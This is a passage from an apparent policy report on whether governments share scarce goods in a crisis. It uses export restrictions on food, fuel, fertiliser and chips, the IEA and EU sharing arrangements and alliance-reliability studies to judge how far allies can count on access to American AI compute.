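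Phone and computer makers have suffered most. Industry analysts cited by CNAS in May 2026 expected the shortage and higher prices to shrink the PC market by 11% that year and the smartphone market by 13%. Even Meta, one of the largest buyers of servers, decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get enough new ones.

Firms sometimes favor reliable customers over higher bidders. CNAS notes that TSMC is reserving capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices, and has reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom. A government could benefit from this preference by renting steady capacity for years before a crisis, instead of asking for a large amount when one begins.

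Governments have intervened, but mainly to get more factories built:

- South Korea aims to double its DRAM capacity within five years (The Business Times' *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (2026)).
- Japan has an investment roadmap with 101.6 trillion yen for AI and chips, according to Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*.
- The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has pressed Samsung to make more memory in America (Farooqui (2026), in *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country*).

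There was no public sign by early December 2026 that any of the three had ordered memory makers to serve domestic buyers first. South Korea has had some reason to do so, even though it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. At a November meeting with the country's science ministry, AI chip companies asked for a more secure local supply of parts, including memory, according to the Seoul Economic Daily.

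This restraint may not last. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in July 2026 that foreign governments had begun intervening on behalf of their own industries. "Right now, companies absorb the pressure," he said, and he expected governments to start pressing each other soon (Moon (2026), in *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). Chey was arguing for faster expansion, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But he also said that very high prices attract new competitors and invite retaliation, which is a reason Seoul might keep sharing.

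### Which parts of compute resemble car chips

Chips are a poor choice for a government that wants to seize supplies quickly. Anyone can use a mask, but a half-finished wafer is no use to whoever holds it, and a finished car chip is useful only to a factory that has designed a product around it. Many chips also cross several borders before anyone can use them, so a state that stops them at one border may cut off its own factories later in the supply chain.

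Mask output caught up with demand within months, but new chip factories take years to build, so a government that decided to keep accelerators at home would have a reason to continue for much longer.

Accelerators that have not yet been installed resemble the chips of 2021. They depend on Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese suppliers, so an American ban on exporting them would risk retaliation from within that supply chain. A running data centre is more like a warehouse full of masks, because it is already finished and can switch from one customer's work to another's within minutes. Much of the capacity that allies rent is also in the United States. The good behaviour of governments in 2021 therefore offers some reassurance to an ally waiting for a delivery of chips, but very little to one that rents computing capacity.

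The stakes in 2021 were also lower than they would be in an AI emergency. The chips were mostly old designs with little military urgency, and going without them meant that cars were delivered late. The US government could have used the Defense Production Act to give carmakers priority, but chose not to. The EU lacked comparable powers over chips and later gave itself some in its Chips Act. During a wave of cyberattacks, a president might be less willing to make American hospitals wait for AI compute.

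## Food and fuel export bans: what the counts show

The disputes over chips were too few to show how often governments hold back a scarce good. There is much more evidence on food and fuel, because governments restrict exports of them every few years and researchers have kept lists of the restrictions since the food crisis of 2007–08. These lists can support very different answers depending on what one counts. Restrictions in a crisis have come from under a tenth of the world's countries, and they have covered more than three-quarters of the trade in a single product.

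### What goes on the lists

Global Trade Alert's definition is as broad here as for masks. Besides bans, taxes and licences, it covers rules that make producers supply the home market first and unannounced government orders. Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Active Custodianship of the WTO*, describe governments informally telling producers to stop exporting, which outsiders learned of only from industry sources and diplomats. They consider these orders especially damaging, because a government that can't see what its suppliers are doing may suspect the worst and restrict its own exports. Compute would suit this kind of order well, because Washington could ask a few cloud companies by telephone to keep capacity free, and an ally might notice only that its requests were taking longer.

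The International Food Policy Research Institute's (IFPRI) *Food and Fertilizer Export Restrictions Tracker* covers only food and fertiliser, but in more detail. It lists bans, quotas, taxes and licence rules, and estimates the share of the world's traded calories they cover. Staff find most measures in news reports and then check them against official sources (Laborde, Mamun and Parent, 2020, *COVID-19 Food Trade Policy Tracker*). The tracker would therefore probably omit an unannounced order, and it misses some published ones too. In May 2025 IFPRI compared its list with others and found 39 measures it had missed. Fifteen of them were still in force, half of all the active measures it then knew of.

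Mamun (2023), in *IFPRI’s Tracker to monitor export restrictions in the food and fertilizer domain*, adds that it is hard to find out when governments lift a measure, and that distinguishing a licence rule from a ban is partly a matter of judgement. Governments had notified the WTO of only 15 measures in Mamun's data, 12 of them after the measures had taken effect.

The OECD keeps a similar inventory for raw materials. OECD (2026) reports that restrictions cover up to 70% of world exports of cobalt and manganese, 47% of graphite and 45% of rare earths. These are shares of trade subject to some rule, from a licence requirement to a ban, so they don't show how much material countries held back. Some of the rules have little to do with shortages. Heerman and Wessel say China has used its licensing of rare earths as leverage over foreign manufacturers.

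As with vaccines, a count of measures may not show large differences in their severity. China and Russia both began to limit exports of urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser, in late 2021. China relied largely on customs inspections, and its exports fell from 5–6 million tonnes in 2021 to 0.26 million in 2024. Russia set quotas but exported 8.2 million tonnes in 2024, compared with about 6 million before the war, according to Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, an analysis on IFPRI's website.

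### Three food crises

The number of countries that restricted exports, even in a single crisis, depends on the scope of the count. For 2007–08, the Food Security Portal's *When Policy Responses Make Things Worse* counts 16 that restricted grains and vegetable oils. The World Bank counted 36, as reported in The Hill's *Trade restrictions making food crisis worse*. Mamun and Laborde (2024), in *Role of International Price and Domestic Inflation in Triggering Export Restrictions*, found 33, and their data allow a consistent comparison with later crises. They count each rule on each product separately, so a ban on ten products is ten measures. They also add up the months each measure lasted, which gives an average duration. Glauber, Laborde and Mamun, in *From bad to worse*, and the Food Security Portal provide the best comparison of the share of trade affected.

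| Crisis | Countries | Measures | Average duration | Share of traded calories restricted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 33 | 868 | 14 months | about 16% (March 2008) | Mamun and Laborde, Glauber and colleagues |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 65 | 13 months | no figure | Mamun and Laborde |
| Covid-19 | 23 | 329 | 2 months | about 8% (peak) | Mamun and Laborde, Glauber and colleagues |
| After the invasion of Ukraine | 38 | 329 | 15 months | almost 17% (May 2022) | Mamun and Laborde, Food Security Portal |

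The Covid-19 row is the exception. In spring 2020 dozens of governments restricted mask exports, but far fewer restricted food exports, and most of those lifted the curbs by late summer. Demand for food was falling at the time. So the same governments, under the same political pressure, treated the two goods very differently because masks were scarcer.

Martin and Anderson estimate that insulation caused 45% of the rise in rice prices before the 2008 peak. For each country, they measured how far the domestic price fell relative to the world price between 2005 and 2008, then averaged these changes, weighted by consumption. The average for rice was 46%. If harvests can't respond quickly and buyers everywhere are equally sensitive to price, the world price must rise by about the same percentage to offset this. The world price actually rose by 127%, to 2.27 times its earlier level, so other causes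 must have raised it by about 55% (1.46 × 1.55 ≈ 2.27). Insulation's share is therefore 46/(46 + 55), or about 45%. The same method gives about 30% for wheat. Both figures include the effect of tariff cuts by importing countries, so export restrictions alone account for a smaller share.

In 2022 governments moved faster. Three countries had food restrictions in force when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and 16 did by early April. The share of traded calories under restriction peaked in late May, when 23 countries had restrictions, then fell to 7.3% by mid-July. But a year after the invasion the World Bank still counted 101 restrictions in place, according to The Business Standard's *Prices of wheat, rice remain elevated*. Miller Magazine reported that countries with a small share of food exports accounted for most of these, which explains how the share of calories could fall while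 so many restrictions remained. The big exporters had reopened much of their trade within two months.

The World Bank's two estimates of the effect on wheat prices are equivalent. It first said that restrictions had raised the price by 9%, and later that they accounted for a quarter of a 52.7% increase. Without that quarter, the price would have risen by about 40%, which would have left it about 9% lower than it was. *The impact of price insulation on world wheat markets*, by Martin and Minot, gives a much higher estimate. It measures how closely domestic prices in many countries follow the world price over time, and finds that insulation roughly doubled the total increase. That method captures every policy that keeps domestic prices steady, including those of importers, whereas the World Bank's estimates cover only export restrictions.

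The World Bank's figure for maize is harder to believe. The Bank attributed more than three-quarters of a 16.7% price rise to restrictions on just 5.2% of shipments. It had earlier estimated that restrictions raised the maize price by about 6%, which would be well under half of the rise.

India's rice restrictions are the closest of these cases to compute, because one country dominated supply. India had about 40% of the world rice market when it banned exports of broken rice and taxed exports of several other kinds in September 2022. On 20 July 2023 it banned exports of non-basmati white rice after a late monsoon raised fears of a poor harvest. Fathelrahman, Osman and colleagues (2024) report that this type made up a quarter of India's rice exports and a tenth of world rice trade. In August India added a tax on parboiled rice exports and a minimum price for basmati exports. Russia announced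 a rice export ban nine days after India's July ban, and the United Arab Emirates stopped rice exports and re-exports for four months, according to The Wire.

India kept the white rice ban for 14 months and the broken rice ban for more than two years. CGIAR's *India's export restrictions on rice continue to disrupt global markets* (2024) reports that the benchmark Thai rice price rose by 22% in the six months after July 2023. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of India's ban from that of other shocks, such as Russia's withdrawal that same month from the deal that let Ukraine ship grain across the Black Sea.

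IFPRI's overall measure, the share of traded calories under restriction, fell from 8% in June 2023 to 6% in July and 3% in August, while India was tightening its controls. The measure did not reflect the importance of this because a worldwide total can fall even when the main supplier of one good is restricting exports.

The restrictions may not have helped Indian consumers much. *Domestic and international impacts of rice export restrictions* (Valera, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) studied daily retail prices in four Indian regions and concluded that the ban was not enough to lower them, although prices in the east became steadier. A government that took back data-centre capacity would be more certain to gain, because the chips would already be running.

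### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The most recent test began on 28 February 2026, when war broke out with Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed. About a fifth of the world's traded oil and a third of its seaborne fertiliser normally pass through it.

On 8 April Evenett and colleagues reported that 77 governments had made 203 interventions in under seven weeks. Seventeen of those governments had imposed a total of 24 export barriers. Global Trade Alert's last update, on 18 June, gives 207 actions (Angeles and Sancho (2026), in *Chokepoint*), but this count is narrower than April's. The April total included price caps, rationing and releases of reserves, which the June update lists separately because they fall outside Global Trade Alert's usual database. There were 302 such actions by then, so the comparable June total is 509.

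Export barriers doubled to 48 over those ten weeks, although the list by country adds up to 47. The number of governments behind them rose only from 17 to 18, so most of the new barriers probably came from governments that had already restricted exports. India accounts for 12, perhaps because it keeps adjusting its taxes on fuel exports. Heerman and Wessel's count, published in late July, is lower, at 26 restrictions by 13 countries. It covers only food and energy, whereas Global Trade Alert also counts fertiliser, steel and manufactured goods.

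The restrictions varied a great deal in severity:

- China told its large refiners in March not to sign new export contracts and to cancel existing ones, according to Heerman and Wessel. This was a government making its own companies renege.
- Thailand banned most exports of refined fuel.
- South Korea capped exports of refined fuel at the previous year's level, so foreign customers as a group could still get their usual amount.
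- India taxed exports of diesel and jet fuel from 26 March, and from July cut those taxes as world prices fell, OPIS's *FACTBOX* reports.

Export barriers made up less than a tenth of the measures governments took. Subsidies were four times as common, with 190 on the two June lists together. This is encouraging because subsidizing fuel leaves it on the market, though it also keeps demand and prices up.

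By April, other suppliers had increased shipments of 10 of 12 products that trade officials tracked, but they had fully replaced the missing Gulf supply of only two, ammonia and a type of plastic, according to UN News (2026).

Researchers at North Dakota State University and IFPRI used a model to estimate how further export restrictions would affect fertiliser prices. If Russia, Egypt and Indonesia withdrew another 3.5 million tonnes of urea, 7% of world trade, they estimate that the price would rise by $134 a tonne. If exporters returned to their 2019–21 practice, they estimate that urea would be cheaper by early 2027 than before the war. The second estimate is probably too hopeful, because it assumes that China would add 5 million tonnes to its very low 2024 exports, but China had already exported 5.8 million tonnes in 2025.

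Global Trade Alert stopped updating its tracker in June because the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum and the Strait of Hormuz was about to reopen. The truce broke down in July, so the best count ends just before the second shock. The WTO's *Strait of Hormuz Trade Tracker* shows that shipping improved only briefly and was still very restricted in July and August.

In response to this second shock, China banned helium exports and eased its limits on fuel, but still controlled fuel shipments closely (Ma, 2026, *As Iran war drags on, China keeps tight grip on fuel exports*). In October it suspended them for a week before approving 3.7 million tonnes for the month (Murray, 2026, *China Approves 3.7 Million Metric Tons for October*). Russia banned diesel exports on 8 July, mainly because Ukrainian drones had damaged its refineries. Six days later Kyrgyzstan, which depends on Russian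 fuel, banned its own fuel exports, a small example of the multiplier effect working through lost deliveries as well as prices.

Crude oil exports recovered before refined fuel exports did. Furlong reported in *Oil Exports Find A Way Past Iranian Attacks, But Refinery Bottleneck Persists* that Middle Eastern crude exports in September were the highest since the war began. In mid-November, ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below normal, according to Schuler (2026) in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*.

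### Which governments restrict

Mamun and Laborde tried to predict food restrictions from monthly data. On average, a country in their sample restricted a given product in 6.4% of months. A large rise in domestic food inflation, about 23 percentage points, raised the probability of a restriction by about 5 points. A similarly large change in the world price raised it by half a point at most. Governments were also more likely to restrict products that made up a large part of their farm output. A country's share of world exports made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with Pelc's report that restrictions are more likely when a few countries dominate production.

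The study is better at explaining when governments restrict than which ones do. It includes only countries that restricted something at some point, so it can't compare them with countries that never did. Because it also controls for each country's fixed characteristics, its finding that restrictions go with low political accountability scores comes from changes within countries over time. It doesn't show that dictatorships restrict more than democracies. The inflation result is also not very robust. In a similar model in *When Policy Responses Make Things Worse*, food inflation stopped being a key driver once the researchers controlled for income, population density and trade, and world prices mattered instead.

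Most of the countries that restricted food exports are developing ones, and Martin and Anderson found that rich countries shielded their rice consumers far less in 2008 than in 1974. Rich countries can afford to let food prices rise, but Global Trade Alert's list of fuel export barriers in 2026 includes the United States, South Korea and Switzerland, alongside China and Iran. Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which also control parts of the AI supply chain, are not on the list, although the Netherlands has one of Europe's main fuel ports. South Korea and the United States had also restricted medical exports in 2020.

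The evidence on elections is thin. IFPRI linked India's August 2023 measures partly to the approaching general election, and India's minimum export price for basmati to important state elections. India lifted most of its rice restrictions in September and October 2024, after the general election. That timing is consistent with an electoral motive, but the harvest could also explain it, and none of these studies tests the effect of elections across countries.

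Large stocks did not prevent restrictions. In mid-May 2026, Thailand had enough oil to meet demand for nearly 120 days but kept its export ban. China held vast reserves but restricted exports within two weeks of the outbreak of war to prevent a shortage. Both countries seem to have acted out of fear. Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, complained that some countries were adding to their reserves while others were releasing theirs. Comparing 2020 with 2022 suggests that stocks matter somewhat, because food stocks other than rice were low in 2022 and countries restricted far more trade than in 2020.

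### Were friends exempted?

Exemptions were fairly common, but they did not mainly benefit military allies. When India banned private wheat exports in May 2022, it promised to keep supplying countries it had signed export agreements with, such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Sri Lanka, according to Policy Forum. It also said it would consider requests from other governments. India made a similar exception for white rice in 2023. Rice Today reports that these sales between governments were one reason prices rose less in Africa than in Asia.

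Other countries favoured their neighbours or trade blocs. Thailand still allowed limited fuel shipments to Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam, all fellow members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. In 2025 Armenia banned grain exports but exempted the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc led by Russia. Membership in that union helped less when Russia itself ran short. Kazakhstan, another member, planned to extend its own fuel export ban into 2027 because Russian deliveries had stopped.

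This is better than we would expect if governments were only trying to shield domestic prices from the world market. They seem to have limited the effect at home by approving small amounts, one buyer at a time. The signed agreements are the most useful precedent for an ally that depends on American compute. Bangladesh and Egypt had theirs before the ban, whereas governments that had to apply afterwards depended on India's goodwill. An Australian agreement with Washington for a fixed amount of emergency capacity would be easier to honour than a general promise not to restrict exports, because American officials would know in advance how much they were giving up.

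### The denominator problem

In the first weeks of the Hormuz crisis, 17 of the 77 governments that acted (22%) restricted exports. That share is an unreliable base rate for supply nationalism, because many of the 77 had no oil, gas or fertiliser to withhold. The Cook Islands, for instance, are on the June list because they took measures to reduce demand. The 77 also exclude governments that did nothing, some of which may have been large exporters that chose to keep selling.

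The 2023 rice count has a better denominator, because *Impact of rice export ban on Indian economy* gives the 2022 world market shares of five large exporters: India (35.5%), Thailand (about 15%), Vietnam (10.5%), Pakistan (7.8%) and the United States (5.6%). Only India imposed major restrictions, so the rate is one in five if each country counts equally. Weighted by exports, the rate is 48% (35.5 out of 74.4).

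| Good and date | Out of what | Share under or imposing restrictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any good, Hormuz crisis, April 2026 | about 195 countries in the world | 9% | Evenett and colleagues |
| Any good, Hormuz crisis, April 2026 | 77 governments that acted | 22% | Evenett and colleagues |
| Rice, 2023 | five large exporters, counted equally | 20% | *Impact of rice export ban on Indian economy* |
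| Rice, 2023 | the same five, weighted by exports | 48% | *Impact of rice export ban on Indian economy* |
| Soybean oil, April 2022 | world exports | 6% | Glauber and colleagues |
| Wheat, April 2022 | world exports | 36% | Glauber and colleagues |
| Palm oil, April 2022 | world exports | 55% | Glauber and colleagues |
| Sunflower oil, April 2022 | world exports | 78% | Glauber and colleagues |
| Nitrogen and phosphate fertiliser, 2026 | exports from outside the Gulf, at 2020–21 volumes | at least 47% | Food Security Portal |

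The fertiliser figure is the combined share of China, Russia, Egypt and Indonesia, which all limited exports in some way. Most of those limits predate the war, so the figure shows how much supply governments already controlled when the strait closed, but very little about how they reacted.

Shares weighted by trade measure how exposed an importer is, but they aren't probabilities. Most of the 55% for palm oil comes from a single decision by Indonesia, without which the figure would have been close to zero. A figure for compute would also depend mostly on one country's decision, because American buyers and owners hold roughly three-quarters of the supply.

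A state that depends on imports would most want to know how often major exporters restrict a good that is running short at home. The lists can't be used to calculate that rate, because they record shortages only in countries that reacted to them. In the rice case, India feared a shortage and restricted exports. If none of the other four exporters feared one, the rate is one out of one, and a single case is too little to base a forecast on.

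Thailand shows why the condition matters. It kept selling rice in 2023, when it had plenty and prices were high. In 2026 it stopped most fuel exports within a month of the strait closing, because it imports most of its crude oil. Thailand would therefore look like a reliable supplier in a count of rice bans and a hoarder in a count of fuel bans. American conduct over compute in the present chronic shortage is weak evidence for the same reason, because the government has not yet had to choose between home users and an ally.

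## Sharing agreements put to the test

A state that depends on imports can ask its suppliers to promise in advance that they will share in a crisis. Few of these promises have been seriously tested. Governments have mostly kept the ones that required little of them. The two most demanding, a duty to reallocate oil among allies and a duty to put a neighbour's households ahead of one's own factories, have never come into operation.

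### The oil-sharing rule that nobody used

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. Britain and France, the Netherlands' partners in the European Community, refused to share oil openly with the Dutch because they feared losing their own Arab supplies. The Dutch government hinted that it might hold back the natural gas it sold to its neighbours. In the end the oil companies spread the shortage by sending non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil to the others, so most importers lost a roughly similar share of their supply.

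Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974 so that governments would share oil under agreed rules in the next shortage. The current version of its treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), requires each member to hold reserves that could replace its net oil imports for 90 days (originally 60). If the group loses 7% or more of its supply, members must also cut consumption and reallocate the remaining oil among themselves.

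Suppose the group has two member countries. The first uses 100 barrels a day and imports 40 of them. The second uses 50 and imports them all. An embargo then cuts the second country's imports by 15 barrels a day, a tenth of the group's consumption. After a compulsory 7% cut, the two countries are allowed to use 93 and 46.5 barrels, or 139.5 in total, but only 135 are available. They must draw the missing 4.5 barrels from their reserves in proportion to their normal imports, so the first draws 2 and the second 2.5. Each country's "supply right" is its allowed use minus this draw, which comes to 91 barrels for the first and 44 for the second. The first country still has its full supply of 100 barrels, so it must give 9 to the second, which has only 35.

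A finding by the IEA's executive director triggers its oil-sharing system, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role*. Members can stop it only by a special majority, so no single government has a veto. But GAO, the US Congress's auditor, warned in 1981 that the system had errors in its data, no comprehensive way to settle price disputes and a misleading picture of emergency stocks. It also said the United States would have to divert imports to other members in most disruptions. The country would benefit in a case like 1973, when it was boycotted.

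Sweden asked for an oil allocation in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, and did not get one. The IEA also did not act in the autumn of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, although the case for acting looked stronger. It said there was no physical shortage, because the market had cut demand by 1.2 million barrels a day (Oil & Gas Journal's *WHAT IEA HAS TOLD THE OIL MARKET*). An Oil & Gas Journal editorial, *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990), predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share.

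We can't know whether they would have, but the IEA's reasoning suggests the trigger was flawed. When the price rises far enough, some buyers give up, and the measured shortage disappears. A compute agreement with the same trigger could fail the same way. If accelerator rental prices tripled, Danish hospitals might stop asking for capacity, and the figures would show supply meeting demand.

### Releasing reserves instead

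IEA members have acted together six times, each time mainly by putting extra oil on the market. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists the occasions: the Gulf War in 1991, Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the Libyan civil war in 2011, Russia's invasion of Ukraine (twice in 2022) and the Hormuz crisis in 2026.

IEA members agreed to act within days of Hurricane Katrina, but the releases of 1991 and 2011 took months to start. The 1991 plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day took effect on 17 January, five and a half months after the invasion of Kuwait. In 2011 twelve members made about 60 million barrels available, and Clayton (2012) dates the start of that release to 23 July, roughly five months after fighting began in Libya. In 2026 members agreed to release 400 million barrels within eleven days of war breaking out. That was more than twice the 183 million they had released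 in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

IEA (2026) published the country-by-country pledges later that month. They came to 426 million barrels, including 28 million from extra production, mostly in Canada. Thirty countries took part. Switzerland and Slovakia, both IEA members, are not on the list. In principle each member contributes in proportion to its oil consumption, but Japan pledged 19% of the total, more than twice its share of consumption, and Australia pledged about 1%, roughly half its share.

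This is the best record of any sharing agreement for scarce goods, but a stock release requires much less of a government than the treaty's allocation rule does. The government sells the oil at a high price, and its own drivers benefit when the world price falls. The government also makes no promise about where the barrels go, so an ally has to outbid everyone else for them. A release doesn't commit anyone to keep exports open either. The United States and South Korea both pledged oil in March, and both are on Global Trade Alert's list of governments that put up barriers to fuel exports in 2026.

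Members have complied less well with the duty to hold reserves. Australia fell below the required 90 days of reserves in 2012 and stayed there for years. The IEA reviews each member's arrangements every five years, so the other members knew about the shortfall, but the treaty has no penalty for it.

### European gas in 2022

The EU's 2017 gas security regulation contains an unusually strong duty to share. A member state that can no longer heat its homes can ask a neighbour with a pipeline connection for help. The neighbour must then send gas in return for fair compensation, even if it has to cut off its own factories. Governments were supposed to agree the terms in pairs by December 2018, but only six pairs had done so by the summer of 2022, when Russia was cutting deliveries.

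No government invoked the duty that winter. In August 2022 EU members instead agreed to try to use 15% less gas than usual until the end of March, with a long list of exemptions. The Council of the EU could have made the target compulsory but never did. Consumption fell by almost 18%. The agreement probably wasn't the only cause, because gas was extremely expensive and the winter was mild. Factories that shut down because they couldn't pay for gas counted towards the target just as much as households that turned down the heating.

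Neighbours did help each other, mainly through trade. In October 2022 France began sending gas directly to Germany for the first time, while many French nuclear reactors were out of service and France needed German electricity. Each country had something the other was short of, and in theory cooperation should last under those conditions.

Some countries also protected themselves. Hungary announced a ban on energy exports in July 2022. Germany filled its gas storage at great expense and charged a levy from October to recover the cost. The levy also applied to gas leaving for Austria and the Czech Republic, so it was in effect a small export tax. Both countries objected, but Germany kept charging it at the border until the end of 2024. Countries outside the EU fared worse, as they had with masks. European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for shipments of liquefied gas.

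### Newer promises between governments

Singapore and New Zealand issued a joint declaration on essential goods on 15 April 2020. They promised not to restrict exports of listed medical products, made a weaker promise to try not to restrict food exports, and invited other countries to join. It is hard to tell whether the declaration changed anything, because Global Trade Alert found that New Zealand did not restrict medical exports to any country in 2020.

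Australia obtained a similar pledge during the Hormuz crisis. In April 2026 the leaders of Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei committed not to restrict refined fuel exports to Australia, the Lowy Institute reports. Singapore alone supplies a quarter of Australia's refined fuel imports. Australia sells food and energy in return, which seems to have given it some leverage. The Australian and Singaporean prime ministers went further and promised a "legally binding" protocol to their free trade agreement (The Star's *Singapore and Australia to keep LNG and diesel trade steady* (2026)). Ministers signed it on 27 July.

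The protocol is binding but requires rather little of the two governments. Under DFAT's *Protocol to the Singapore-Australia Free Trade Agreement*, each "shall endeavour not to adopt or maintain" export restrictions on oil products, liquefied natural gas and other goods that the two may add. If Singapore decides to restrict diesel, it must first give notice, consider the harm to Australia and seek to limit the restriction to what is necessary. It must also review the restriction as conditions improve. Either side can demand emergency consultations, which must begin within 30 days. That is slow for an emergency, given that Washington and 3M settled their dispute over masks in four days.

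The promise also covers only restrictions made under a clause in world trade law that lets governments limit exports temporarily to relieve critical shortages of essential goods. It would not cover restrictions made on security grounds, the reason Washington has given for most of its chip controls. An ally that copied this wording into a compute agreement would have no protection against those restrictions.

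The protocol sets no penalty of its own. The *Protocol to the Singapore-Australia Free Trade Agreement* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, says it will enter into force once both countries complete their domestic procedures. The April pledge came six weeks into a crisis, when Singapore already knew roughly how much fuel it had, so the next shortage will be the first real test of a promise made in advance.

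The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, is more ambitious. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the World Health Organization access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them, at least half as a donation. Poorer countries would receive something from the first week instead of waiting for a surplus, as they did with COVAX. But companies would be making the promise, and a government could still block exports, as India did with the Serum Institute's doses.

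The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. The details of its sharing system are in an unfinished annex, and the agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt that annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Governments could not finish the annex by the World Health Assembly of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. A few delegations saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The United States, which has left the WHO, is not taking part.

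### How often allies fight when they have promised to

Supply agreements have been tested too few times to calculate how often they are honoured, so military alliances, which have been tested many more times, are a useful comparison. Political scientists have counted how often states honoured their alliances when war broke out, and their results range from 14% to 75%.

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that allies kept their commitments 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944 in cases where the treaty applied. Earlier studies had found that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time, but those studies included many wars in which the treaty did not require anyone to fight. Some treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and some promised only neutrality. Leeds and her co-authors read the treaties and counted only the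 cases they covered.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended the period to 2003 and found that allies honoured their commitments 50% of the time, or 41% for defence pacts alone. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives enough detail to split the 41% by period. Defence pacts were tested 59 times up to 1944 and 43 times from 1945, and allies honoured only 14% of the later ones. That works out at 36 of 59 honoured in the first period (61%) and 6 of 43 in the second.

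| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share honoured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Defence, offence and non-aggression pacts | 74.5% | Leeds and colleagues, Storm |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All types | 50% | Storm |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence pacts | 61% | calculated from Storm |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% | Storm |

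Part of the gap comes from what each figure includes. A non-aggression pact is easier to keep than a promise to fight, because a state can honour it by doing nothing. The rest comes mostly from the years after 1945, which are an unusual sample. The data count each alliance in each war separately, so one war can produce several broken promises. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) estimates with updated data that, over two centuries, states fulfilled about two-thirds of their alliances when a war invoked them. It also finds a lower rate after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but attributes this to a small number of closely related cases.

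Storm objects mainly to how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann define an honoured promise. They count a state as having fought only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or sent at least 1,000 troops. By that standard the United States has not kept a single alliance commitment since 1945, but there are only five American cases. One is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when US warships escorted supply convoys to islands under Chinese bombardment. Two come from a 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had promised to defend both sides. No case involves NATO. Its members invoked their defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data cover only wars between states.

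The promises tested in war are also unusual. An attacker will usually prefer a victim whose allies look unreliable, so the strongest alliances may never be tested, which makes alliances look less reliable than they are. Only 19% of the defence pacts active after 1945 were tested, compared with 53% before. Governments also avoid promising what they don't expect to do, which has the opposite effect. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds argues that states which accept the burdens of an alliance mostly intend to honour it, so violations tend to follow a later change in a state's power or in how it makes policy. She also finds that major powers break their promises more often, probably because they suffer less for it. This matters for compute because the main supplier is the most powerful state.

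### Is a promise to supply like a promise to fight?

Promises to share supplies and promises to send soldiers both come due when keeping them takes the greatest sacrifice, and no court can make a government comply in time. Sending chips is a far smaller sacrifice than sending soldiers, so on that basis alone a supply promise should be easier to keep.

But an attack on one ally usually leaves the others with troops to spare, while a global shortage hits every country at once, and the supplier's own voters want the same goods. The alliance figures are a better guide to a cyberattack on Denmark alone than to a wave of attacks that also hits American hospitals. It is also easy to tell whether an army has turned up, but a cloud company can deliver late, or deliver 40% of what it owes, and leave people arguing over whether it broke its promise. I expect partial delivery to be the usual outcome,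 and a count of honoured and broken promises would miss it.

States that depend on allies don't seem to rely on their promises alone. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler note that Poland raised its military budget by 60% even after President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory.

### Which designs held up

| Agreement | What each member promises | Who checks | Penalty | Way out | Record |
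|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA allocation rule | To give up oil above a calculated share | IEA, from national and company data | None | Special majority can stop it | Never used |
| IEA reserves | To hold 90 days of net imports and join releases | Review by other members | None | Members agree each release | Six releases; Australia long below 90 days |
| EU gas solidarity | To put a neighbour's homes before its own industry | European Commission | EU courts | Last resort only, for compensation | Never used |
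| EU gas savings | To try to use 15% less | Published consumption data | None while voluntary | Many exemptions | Target exceeded, with help from prices and weather |
| Australia–Singapore protocol | To try not to restrict exports | Notice and consultation | None of its own | Shortage at home, after notice | Signed in July 2026 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Access to 20% of manufacturers' output | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not yet open for signature |

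The agreements that governments carried out let each government decide how much to give, and the giver also benefited. Releasing oil lowers the price at home as well as abroad, and saving gas left each country with more in storage. This fits Gouel's model of export restrictions, in which governments can keep a modest promise during a crisis that would make them break an ambitious one. Reciprocity probably helped France and Germany in 2022, and it gave Singapore a reason to keep supplying diesel to Australia.

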